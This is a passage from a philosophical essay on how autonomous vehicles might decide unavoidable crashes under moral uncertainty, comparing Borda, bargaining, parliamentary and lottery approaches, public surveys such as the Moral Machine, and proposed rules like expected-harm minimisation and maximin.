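The vehicle now stays in its lane. Variance normalisation, which rescales the theories to a common spread, switches from Wall to Stay too. With only two options, its rescaled scores are also 1 and -1, so the totals are the same. Under MEC with fixed scales, Wall still wins by -4.60 to -5.25, because neither total includes Pavement's scores.

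MacAskill and colleagues accept that both of their methods have this feature, but tentatively think it isn't fatal. Voting theorists dislike it partly because voters can exploit it by misreporting their rankings, a problem that doesn't arise when the voters are moral theories. That is a fair reply for someone deliberating alone, but a car maker controls the list of options and could use it to change the result without changing the credences or the rankings.

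It could also do so by accident. A trajectory planner may generate dozens of paths and discard the poor ones early to save time. Discarding Pavement before applying the Borda rule puts the pedestrians in danger, while discarding it afterwards endangers the passenger. Near-duplicates can also change the result. With four almost identical versions of Stay on the list, one Pavement and one Wall, Stay wins by 0.4 to 0.2. In general, Wall beats Stay only if paths like Pavement make up more than a fifth of the list. How densely the planner samples each part of the road would then determine who is put at risk, and the engineer who chose that setting might have considered only processing time.

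MacAskill and colleagues solve the problem of duplicates by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option in two also splits its size. Adding copies of Stay then doesn't change the result. But somebody has to set the sizes, and Wall still wins only if Pavement's size is more than a fifth of the total.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest excluding an option from normalisation if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. This excludes Pavement, so variance normalisation would select Stay whether or not the planner had generated Pavement. However, only two options then remain, and stakes do not affect the method's result when there are only two, as Baker objected.

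The test doesn't fix the Borda rule in every case. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a manager choosing among three job applicants, with 30% credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. No applicant fails the test, and C wins under the Borda rule. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60% to 40%.

### An imaginary parliament

Bostrom's *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009) describes a different political model, which he was developing with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and one should do whatever the parliament decides. The delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being adopted, but in fact the option with the most votes always wins. Their belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with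 small parties.

Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. This person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would concede everything else to secure that donation.

He called the model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined". He didn't specify which options the delegates could propose, what deals they would reach, what would happen if talks failed, or whether they would meet for each decision or once for a whole life. Different answers can produce different decisions, so engineers couldn't program a vehicle from his description. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) specifies a voting method, proportional chances voting, but leaves the scale of the decisions to common sense. It also shows how flexible the model is by treating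 My Favourite Theory as a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power, and MEC as one in which delegates score every option and may not make deals.

In a parliament of 100 delegates voting on the three-manoeuvre case, the 40 delegates for Theory 1 would vote for Wall and the other 60 for Stay, unless somebody could offer a deal. We need a more exact model of bargaining to find out whether a deal is possible.

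### Nash bargaining and the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. It starts from a "disagreement point", which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. For each option a, one works out how much better a is than this fallback on each theory, raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, and multiplies the results:

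N(a) = (u₁(a) - d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) - d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) - dₙ)^pₙ

In this formula, uᵢ(a) is the option's score on theory i, dᵢ is the fallback's score on that theory, and pᵢ is the credence in that theory. The option with the highest product wins, provided it is no worse than the fallback on any theory. Lotteries over the options count as options too.

This formula works without an exchange rate between the theories. Tripling Theory 2's scores multiplies every product by the same number, 3^0.35, so the winner doesn't change. Splitting a theory into two identical copies also makes no difference, because their exponents add up to the original one. The formula favours compromises because it multiplies the gains. Suppose two theories score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the fallback is (0, 0). The middle option wins whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and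 0.7.

The difficulty with bargaining is choosing a fallback, the outcome if the theories fail to agree. Failed wage talks may lead to a strike, but talks between theories are imaginary, so there is no actual outcome to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, including each theory's worst available score, doing nothing, and a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with probability equal to the credence in that theory. They find none uniquely compelling.

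The choice matters in the three-manoeuvre case. Suppose the fallback is each theory's worst score, counting only Stay and Wall. If the vehicle hits the wall with probability q and otherwise stays in its lane, the product is proportional to q^0.4 × (1 - q)^0.6, which is highest when q is 0.4. The solution is a lottery with a 40% chance of Wall and a 60% chance of Stay. If Pavement also counts, the fallback drops from -2 to -10 on Theory 2 and from -6 to -8 on Theory 3. Wall then scores well above the fallback on all three theories, and the solution is to hit the wall for certain. So the unwanted manoeuvre can change the answer here too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise this danger and see it as a reason to leave options like Pavement out when setting the fallback.

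### Why a single crash leaves nothing to trade

A lottery over the options each theory ranks highest is a more natural fallback, since each theory then has influence in proportion to its credibility. Here the lottery is again Wall with probability 0.4 and Stay with probability 0.6. If a theory's score for a lottery is the average of its scores for the outcomes, the fallback scores -8.4 on Theory 1, -0.8 on Theory 2 and -5.4 on Theory 3.

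Bargaining leaves the lottery unchanged, because no other lottery over the three manoeuvres is better on one theory without being worse on another. Raising the chance of Wall is better on Theory 1 but worse on Theories 2 and 3, and lowering it does the reverse. Adding some chance of Pavement doesn't help either. Moving one percentage point from Stay to Pavement is a gain on Theory 1, but it is such a large loss on Theory 2 that five points must move from Wall to Stay to make up for it. On Theory 1, that second move loses ten times what the first gained.

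That might change if the vehicle could also slow down by scraping along the wall, which would leave each pedestrian with a 0.35 risk of death and the passenger with a 0.1 risk. This path would score -8 on Theory 1 and -3.5 on Theory 3. If Theory 2's penalty shrinks in proportion to the risk moved, the path would score about -0.3 on that theory and beat the lottery on all three. Searching for such paths may do more good than improving the rule for choosing between Stay and Wall.

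### One crash or all of them

Bargaining can also work across several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each pair of numbers below gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

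| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | (10, -10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (-9, -9) | (-10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. She then has a one-in-four chance of killing one person and supporting the homeless, which is bad on both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, she should let two die and fund extinction work, which is nearly ideal on both.

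In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) likewise suggests that representatives of the theories could trade over time when a single choice can't be divided. A fleet of vehicles would give them many chances to trade. Suppose the fleet faces the three-manoeuvre case and a second kind of crash equally often. In the second, braking gives each of two pedestrians a 0.3 risk of death, and swerving gives one bystander a 0.5 risk. Swerving is better by 1 point on Theory 1, while braking is better by 2 points on Theory 3 and, we assume, by 6 on Theory 2. The representatives could either hold a separate lottery for each crash or agree that vehicles will always hit the wall in the first kind and always brake in the second. The table gives each policy's gain over the worst possible pair of manoeuvres on each theory.

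| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries | 2.0 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Agreed rule | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The agreed rule is better according to all three theories, and MEC also recommends it with the original scales. But the people in the crashes haven't agreed to anything. A passenger who dies at the wall gains nothing from the bystander's safety in some other crash. Supporters of Theory 2, in particular, might deny that sparing one person can offset a wrong done to another.

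Bargaining over choices separately can give different results from bargaining over them together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard as a serious defect. Nobody can bargain over every choice of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is better than bargaining.

### Dividing resources in proportion

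In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) are more hopeful. They start with Jane, who is giving away her fortune and can't decide between a theory that favours deworming children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. Under MEC she would almost always give everything to one cause.

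In their model, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the resources equal to one's credence in the theory. The representatives can make contracts with each other, and the fallback is that each spends its own share as it likes. Suppose Jane is instead evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is bad. Without a contract, one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. If spending everything on malaria nets is worth 3 on each theory and the fallback is worth 0, the Nash product rises from 0 to 3 × 3 = 9, so Jane should buy nets.

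Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that proportional division gives no guidance when the options are indivisible. A vehicle, for example, must either hit a wall or avoid it. They offer two ways to extend the model but don't choose between them.

The first gives each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence in that representative's theory. Someone with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

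In the second, the representatives bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, but the decision-maker then takes whichever option had the best chance of winning. In the three-manoeuvre case, this keeps the vehicle in its lane without randomising. But when the representatives have nothing to trade, the method amounts to My Favourite Option and so also ignores stakes.

They answer the worry about arbitrary groupings by saying that people should bargain over the plans they can decide on now. Nobody can settle a whole life in advance, but Jenny can settle both her choices. This answer suits a car maker well, since the company can adopt one rule for all the crashes it foresees. It would still need to estimate how often each kind of crash will occur, because the terms of a deal depend on those frequencies.

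### Drawing lots

A real lottery would affect the people in the three-manoeuvre case as follows.

| | Always Stay | Always Wall | Lottery (0.6 Stay, 0.4 Wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian's risk of death | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Passenger's risk of death | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Expected deaths | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 |

There is something to be said for this as fair treatment. Nobody is singled out in advance, and the highest risk that anyone faces is 0.30, lower than on any fixed manoeuvre. Theory 3 should arguably score the lottery at -3, not at the average of -5.4, if what matters is each person's risk before the draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that theories average over risks and admit they don't know how to include theories that don't. (The deadlock in the single crash survives either way, since Theories 1 and 2 are enough to block every change.)

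But the 40% and 60% come from credences in theories, not from the claims of the pedestrians and the passenger. As MacAskill and colleagues point out in another context, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A lottery designed to be fair to these three people would hit the wall about 45% of the time, giving each of them a risk of about 0.27. Awkwardly for that aim, including Pavement in the draw could lower the highest risk to about 0.20 by exposing a bystander who would otherwise have been safe.

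As public policy, the lottery would kill an average of 84 people in a hundred such crashes, compared with 60 for always hitting the wall. Under MEC with the original scales, the lottery scores -4.99, and no lottery can score higher than the best option in it. Someone who rejects those scales can reject that verdict too, but would still have to explain the 24 extra deaths to people who give Theory 1 the most credence of the three.

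Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the defence that a lottery is as good as a compromise because, if many people each randomise, the overall result is almost certain to be a split. They think this confuses what one person should do under moral uncertainty with how a population should coordinate. There is also less reason to want a split with vehicles than with a charity budget. Dividing a budget makes sense if the first donations to each cause do the most good, but a passenger who dies at the wall loses just as much however many have died before.

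The lottery is also hard to justify to the person who loses. The maker would have to tell the passenger's family that it had 0.60 credence that hitting the wall was wrong, and that the vehicle hit it anyway because of a random number. Drawing lots is much easier to defend when two equally sick patients need the only ventilator and would benefit equally from it. A coin toss gives each the same chance and saves as many lives on average as any other way of choosing between them.

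## Whose moral views should a public rule reflect?

The engineers in the three-manoeuvre case have credences of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the three theories, but it isn't clear whose beliefs these numbers describe. A car company or a transport ministry doesn't believe things the way a person does. The people who run it have beliefs but may disagree with each other, and the pedestrians in the road may share none of their views.

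An institution could use one of three substitutes. It could ask experts how likely each theory is to be true. It could survey the public and treat the share of people who hold each view as the credence in it. Or it could follow a rule that a legislature has agreed on, in which case it might not need credences at all.

These substitutes would justify different things. If some people are better than others at ethics, their judgement is a reason to think a rule is right. A survey can show that a rule reflects what people think. A political decision can give an institution the authority to impose a rule even on people who think it is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that moral uncertainty creates the need for this last kind of justification. If we knew which rule was correct, we could defend it by showing that it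 was correct.

### Popularity and probability

How strongly a survey supports a moral theory depends on how good the respondents are at ethics and whether they made up their minds independently. So if 60 out of 101 people prefer Theory 1 to Theory 2, and the other 41 prefer Theory 2, it doesn't follow that the credence in Theory 1 should be 60 ÷ 101, or about 0.59.

The same survey can support almost any credence in Theory 1, depending on how likely each person was to pick the true theory. Suppose one of the two theories is true, both seemed equally likely before the survey, and people chose independently. If each person had a 0.6 chance of being right, each vote for Theory 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for Theory 2 divides them by 1.5. Theory 1 has 19 more votes, so the odds are 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,200 to 1, and the credence in it should be above 0.999.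 If everyone was only guessing, the credence should stay at 0.5. If each person had only a 0.4 chance of being right, the majority is strong evidence that Theory 1 is false.

Condorcet's jury theorem relies on similar assumptions. It states that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided the voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet these conditions, although some versions of the theorem have weaker conditions. They add that one could also apply the theorem to a panel of experts. They also note that it assumes there is a correct answer, which some supporters of democratic methods doubt. Ethics also has no agreed list of answers against which to measure anyone's reliability.

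### What people choose

The largest survey on crashes of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Participants saw a vehicle with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. More than a million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. They mostly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also tended to favour people who were obeying the law, people of higher social status, the physically fit, and women.

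Critics object that the experiment forced people to choose, so someone who thought a victim's sex shouldn't matter still had to pick the man or the woman. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat people equally. When the choice was between a young and an old victim, 77.3% of participants in one study and 61.1% in another chose equal treatment.

But "equally" is vague, as Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They think people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. An impartial vehicle still needs a further rule to determine what it does. They asked 102 people about three pairs of victims: a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, and a child and an elderly person. For each pair, participants could choose to kill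 one, kill the other, or follow an impartial rule. The rule was inaction in one version of the question, a random choice in another, and alternating between the two kinds of victim in the third.

Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it more often when it meant taking no action (76%) than when it meant choosing at random (67%) or alternating (61%). Their choices varied even more with the pair of victims, from 90% for the man and the woman to 74% for the doctor and the homeless person and only 41% for the child and the elderly person. That last figure is much lower than Bigman and Gray's. Paulo and colleagues suggest the difference may be because their own question spelled out what equal treatment would involve. If a change of wording can turn a majority into a minority, a regulator should be careful about inferring credences from a survey.

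Each case also had one possible victim on each side, so the study can't show whether people would still favour inaction if it led to more deaths. This is the difficulty in the three-manoeuvre case, where inaction means staying in the lane but saving as many lives as possible means hitting the wall. Impartiality rules out none of the manoeuvres, since none depends on anyone's age or sex, and a random choice could produce any of the three.

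Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany about ordinary driving instead. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. Moving it closer to either one made a collision with that one more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a crash.

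On average, participants left more room for the car with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, so they accepted a slightly higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In earlier surveys about crashes in which someone was certain to die, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but preferred to ride in cars that protected them.

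Theory 1 would also recommend driving slightly off-centre. Near the middle, a small move hardly changes the total chance of a crash, but it makes a crash that kills many people less likely and one that kills few people more likely. However, only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who began the survey answered both comprehension questions correctly, so those who remained may not represent Germany even if the original sample did. People also find it easier to be generous when a risk is imaginary.

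### What the engineers think

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts on automated vehicles. Of these, 33 had direct experience developing the vehicles and three worked for regulators. In one of the two cases they discussed, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, for example by adding people, to see whether the experts would change their minds.

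Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives, ten to the rules of the road, and ten to who was responsible for the risk. Five cared about whether the people at risk were good or valuable to society, and three insisted on protecting the occupant. Eight kept their view of the boulder case because the occupant had chosen to take the risk of travelling and the pedestrian hadn't. One expert applied this reasoning even to children in the car, since their parents had accepted the risk for them. Thirteen experts didn't change their minds in either case, eight changed them in both, and 11 wavered without settling on a new view.

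These counts can't be used as credences, because one person could give several reasons and the interviewers asked different follow-up questions depending on the first answer. Milford and colleagues accept that their method can't show which considerations the experts thought most important. More basically, these are experts on vehicles, and knowing how to build a trajectory planner doesn't make someone more likely to be right about whether a passenger should die to save a pedestrian. Moral philosophers might have a better claim, but they disagree, and a company could get the answer it wanted by choosing which of them to ask.

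### Turning answers into decisions

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, put public opinion into the formula for MEC by replacing the credence in a theory with the share of the population that holds it. They estimated these shares from a survey in which 99 Dutch car commuters each judged 16 road schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

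Martinho and colleagues used a latent-class model, which sorts people into groups with similar preferences without defining the groups in advance. The largest group, 65% of people, cared about all four effects, especially injuries. Another 22% cared mostly about shorter journeys, and 14% cared only about lower tax. Martinho and colleagues then imagined two AI systems choosing between policies. One used the preferences of all three groups, weighted by size, and the other used a single set of preferences for everyone. The two systems disagreed on 85 of 5,000 randomly generated pairs of policies, or 1.7%. Martinho and colleagues take this as a sign that moral uncertainty matters, but the low rate could equally show that it rarely affected the choice of policy in this survey.

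Calling these groups moral theories is also a stretch, since wanting lower car tax is not a moral theory. The number of groups was partly a matter of judgement. A standard statistical criterion favoured at least four, but Martinho and colleagues thought that would be too many to interpret.

The method doesn't avoid the Scale Problem either. A model of this kind measures the strength of a group's preferences relative to the randomness in its members' answers. If two groups have the same priorities but one answers more consistently, the consistent group gets larger numbers and so has more influence per person. This scaling may be reasonable for predicting choices, but the larger numbers don't show that more is at stake for the consistent group.

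Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, used the Moral Machine answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 of their dilemmas. They wrote down six principles, three utilitarian and three duty-based, and measured how often each person's choices clearly fitted each principle. They used the results to divide the 100 delegates in an imaginary parliament among the principles. The parliament then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by My Favourite Theory and by the Borda rule.

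The Borda rule seemed to respect more of the principles on average, but results varied so much between dilemmas that Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to call it better. They concluded that the outcome depends heavily on how one formulates the principles. For example, one principle was to save as many years of life as possible. They assumed that children are 10, elderly people are 60 and everyone lives to 85, so a child has 75 years left and an elderly person 25, and one child counts as much as three elderly people. If they had assumed that elderly people are 70, one child would count as much as five.

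Kuilman and colleagues called another principle "contractarian", but it protected only pedestrians who were crossing legally. Supporters of Theory 3, who want to minimise the highest risk to any one person, would have had no delegates. The researchers also left out virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, because they couldn't formalise it well. People's choices don't reveal their reasons. Someone who saves three law-abiding pedestrians instead of one jaywalker may care about the numbers, the law or both.

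### When credences depend on the option

Survey questions leave out most of the details of a real emergency. Szabo and Modgil therefore argue that credences taken from surveys should change with the situation, and can differ between options in the same situation.

In the main example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The right room contains an unconscious patient, and the left room contains insulin that could save many people if a military blockade continues. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of both options. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows a general rule where it has one and calculates only where it doesn't. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but none that covers the insulin.

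| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism (credence 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism (credence 0.4) | 4 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, fixed credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, so with fixed credences it wins easily. But the robot has little computing power, which makes its calculations unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score depends on a calculation. They then rescale the credences for each option to add up to 1. For the left room, both scores depend on calculations, so the credences become 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to the original 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, only act utilitarianism's score does, so the credences become 0.06 and 0.40, or about 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The right room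 then scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, and the robot saves the patient, although both theories rank that option lower.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires one option to rank above another overall if it does so on every theory. Szabo and Modgil prove that a whole class of rules, including MEC, can violate the principle. They don't think this is a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women once had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, largely because they were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

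The comparison isn't convincing. Men and women at Berkeley applied to different departments, so it was right to weight the departments differently for each group, but which moral theory is true doesn't depend on which room the robot enters. If the forecast about the blockade is unreliable, the robot should change the scores that depend on it and leave the credences alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon and the insulin will be worth nothing. The left room's scores then fall to 0.5 and 2, giving a total of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1. The right room still has 1.2, so the robot saves the patient without overruling both theories.

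The violation would be even harder to defend in public, because Szabo and Modgil treat credences as the shares of people who support each theory. Their robot could therefore reject an option that everybody preferred. But the adjustment can't reverse every unanimous ranking. In the three-manoeuvre case, Pavement could never beat Wall, because Pavement's best score on any theory is -8 and Wall's worst is -6.

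### Giving reasons to the people at risk

A public body also has to explain its decisions, and van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that it cannot do so if it uses MEC. He imagines a government in a pandemic choosing between no lockdown, a partial lockdown and a full lockdown. The government has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory that gives priority to the most vulnerable and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. With his invented scores, MEC favours a full lockdown, which gets 31 points while the other two options get 26 each. The Borda rule favours a partial lockdown, and maximin favours no lockdown.

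A government that followed one moral theory could tell citizens that they have to stay at home to protect the most vulnerable, but a government that used MEC could only tell them that a full lockdown had the highest total. Van de Poel finds this technocratic. He grants that the calculation describes a procedure and that people accept election results for procedural reasons, but a calculation based on one decision-maker's credences lacks the democratic legitimacy of an election.

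He seems to exaggerate the first problem. A car maker that used MEC could give the passenger's family moral reasons for hitting the wall. Doing so reduced expected deaths from 1.0 to 0.6, and the maker judged this more important than the wrong of moving the danger to the passenger. But the total does hide how the maker arrived at the weights of these reasons. Theory 2 takes 0.70 points off Wall's total, based on a credence of 0.35 and a penalty of 2. A credence of 0.07 and a penalty of 10 would have the same effect. In the first case the maker thinks the wrong is quite likely to be real but minor, and in the second it thinks the wrong would be grave but probably isn't real. The family could reasonably want to know which the maker believed, and the maker could tell them by publishing the credences and scores separately.

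Van de Poel would prefer decision-makers to treat the theories as sources of different reasons, all of which may be relevant, rather than as rivals of which only one is true. They should then adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Moral doubt can be a reason to gather more information, take extra precautions or choose a policy that is easy to reverse. He also suggests adapting Sven Ove Hansson's method of imagining how a decision would look after each possible outcome, and avoiding outcomes unacceptable on any credible theory.

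This is good advice for a government that can review a lockdown every week. It helps less with the three-manoeuvre case, where every option could end in a death that is unacceptable under some credible theory. Van de Poel accepts that decision-makers may then have to look for the least unacceptable outcome, but that means weighing the theories against each other again. Two committees could also deliberate equally well and reach different rules, so an outsider reading their minutes could check that they considered the right reasons but not that they reached the right answer.

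### A political question?

Some philosophers think the search for the right moral theory is a mistake. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez distinguish moral questions from political ones. A driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question about what she should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right. A society regulating automated vehicles faces a political question about what "we" should do, given our shared ends and the means available. On their view, a good traffic law serves the community's own ends, such as safety and freedom, in the order the community ranks them.

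They reject programming vehicles with the majority's answers to the Moral Machine, because a view isn't right just because most people hold it. They argue that legislators should treat the public's moral views as social facts to consider when designing a workable policy. Legislators can also overrule a popular view, as Germany's Ethics Commission did when it rejected any distinction between victims by age.

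This gives a regulator a clearer job than finding out which ethical theory is true. But most of the disagreement between the theories reappears as disagreement about ends. Parliament would still have to decide how much a passenger's safety matters compared with a pedestrian's, and a community could rank its ends unjustly. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues accept that anyone can criticise a political decision on moral grounds, but deny that such criticism always takes priority.

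The stronger argument for a political decision is that the rule will be imposed on people who disagree with it. Steingrüber and Baum think an AI system's rules coerce its users only if the users can't easily switch to another system, so a choice of several differently designed systems may solve the problem. That might work for passengers, who can buy another car, but not for pedestrians, who can't choose which cars drive past them.

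Even so, a democratic procedure needs rules about who votes and how, and some people may reasonably reject those rules too. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that the people affected might agree on too little to be useful. In the three-manoeuvre case, those people might agree only to forbid Pavement, leaving the choice between Stay and Wall open. If a legislature passed a law requiring vehicles only to "minimise harm", the maker would have to decide whether moving danger onto someone is itself a harm, and the public would not have voted on that.

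## What rules have been proposed for unavoidable crashes?

Some engineers think the three-manoeuvre case should never arise. One is David Twohig, a former director at the driverless-taxi company Waymo. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article on a French motoring site, he says that journalists and philosophers discuss such dilemmas but engineers don't, because they design automated cars never to get into one and, unlike human drivers, never to react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions also rejects the idea of such dilemmas.

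This is a good design goal, but other road users can endanger even a perfect vehicle. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, imagines one waiting at a traffic light, with queues on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state, in which a crash will follow whatever the machine does. A vehicle can check its planned path for such states, but even perfect sensors can't rule them out while people and animals move unpredictably. Waymo has claimed less than Twohig does. Reed (2021) reports that the company simulated 72 fatal crashes with its system replacing the human driver, and claimed that its vehicles could avoid most collisions and make the unavoidable ones less severe.

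A vehicle that can't avoid a crash may have no choice about who gets hurt. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a slow vehicle is unlikely to face a dilemma, while a fast one probably won't have enough control to choose between victims. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument, but thinks trolley cases would be useful even if they never happened. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which predicts quite well how real gases behave even though it assumes that their particles take up no space.

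In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle can brake and let him hit them, or accelerate into him, which would kill him and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the vehicle to brake. If he is right, reducing harm can't be all that matters, and engineers can learn this from the case even if it never happens.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that an expected value combines probabilities and values, and that trolley cases help with the values. Such cases can show whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and engineers need to know this even when a death is only likely. Keeling's reply seems right, but it doesn't show that vehicles need a special rule for dilemmas.

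### Braking in lane

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, makes a more practical objection. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student. He doubts that vehicles will have enough information to choose well, because current systems can't reliably recognise someone's age or sex, or count the people present. If one of the two pedestrians in the three-manoeuvre case were hidden behind the other, the vehicle would estimate 0.5 expected deaths for Stay instead of 1.0. A vehicle programmed to minimise expected deaths would then stay in its lane and endanger both.

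Leaving the road adds further dangers, such as poor grip, rolling over and hitting people the sensors have missed. Hölzer concludes that vehicles should brake and not swerve by default, at least until they can manage these uncertainties. In the three-manoeuvre case, this means Stay. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) similarly argues from moral and legal responsibilities that vehicles shouldn't swerve if doing so would put others at risk, even if it would be right to divert the trolley in the standard case.

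Braking in lane is easy to program and predict. But if the risk estimates are accurate, it leads to 0.4 more expected deaths than hitting the wall, so Hölzer's caution would be justified here only if the hidden dangers of leaving the lane added more than 0.4 expected deaths.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Many researchers have shifted from studying rare dilemmas to studying how ordinary driving distributes risk. As Krügel and Uhl note, critics of trolley cases object that traffic involves risks rather than certain outcomes. For example, a vehicle that gives a cyclist more room when passing may move closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions of such passes, tiny risks can add up to several deaths, although no vehicle faces anything like a trolley case.

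In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission treated dilemmas as extreme cases of managing risk. One rule could then cover both overtaking and unavoidable crashes, and the three-manoeuvre case would be unusual only because its risks are so large.

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that a vehicle can normally satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for instance by slowing down near cyclists, and needs a rule for competing claims only when it can't. The cyclist example suggests that the difference between the two situations is one of degree, because even careful driving leaves some risk that somebody has to bear.

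### Minimising expected harm

Goodall gives a simple formula for the expected harm of a path X, where s(x) is the severity of an outcome x and P(x | X) is its probability on that path:

f(X) = Σ s(x) × P(x | X).

The vehicle then takes the path with the lowest total. If severity is just the number of deaths, this rule is the same as Theory 1's, and the vehicle hits the wall.

Estimating the probability of each crash is technically hard, but justifying the severity assigned to it is harder. In Goodall's example, a bus swerves into an automated vehicle's lane on a narrow bridge. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash but might avoid one altogether. To compare the first two options, someone has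 to decide how many moderate injuries are as bad as one severe injury.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen objects to adding small harms together without limit. He thinks a driver should start a rockslide that will crush a thousand empty parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. He therefore counts only harms that are serious enough compared with the others at stake. An engineer could sort harms into about five classes, from death down to damaged property, and have the vehicle reduce the risk of death before considering anything less serious. This doesn't change the result for the three-manoeuvre case, where the only harm is death.

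### Protecting whoever is worst off

Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, bases his rule on John Rawls's original position, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Rawls thought that self-interested people in this position would use maximin. Leben therefore has the vehicle find the lowest chance of survival that anyone has on each path and choose the path where that chance is highest, which is Stay, as the first section showed.

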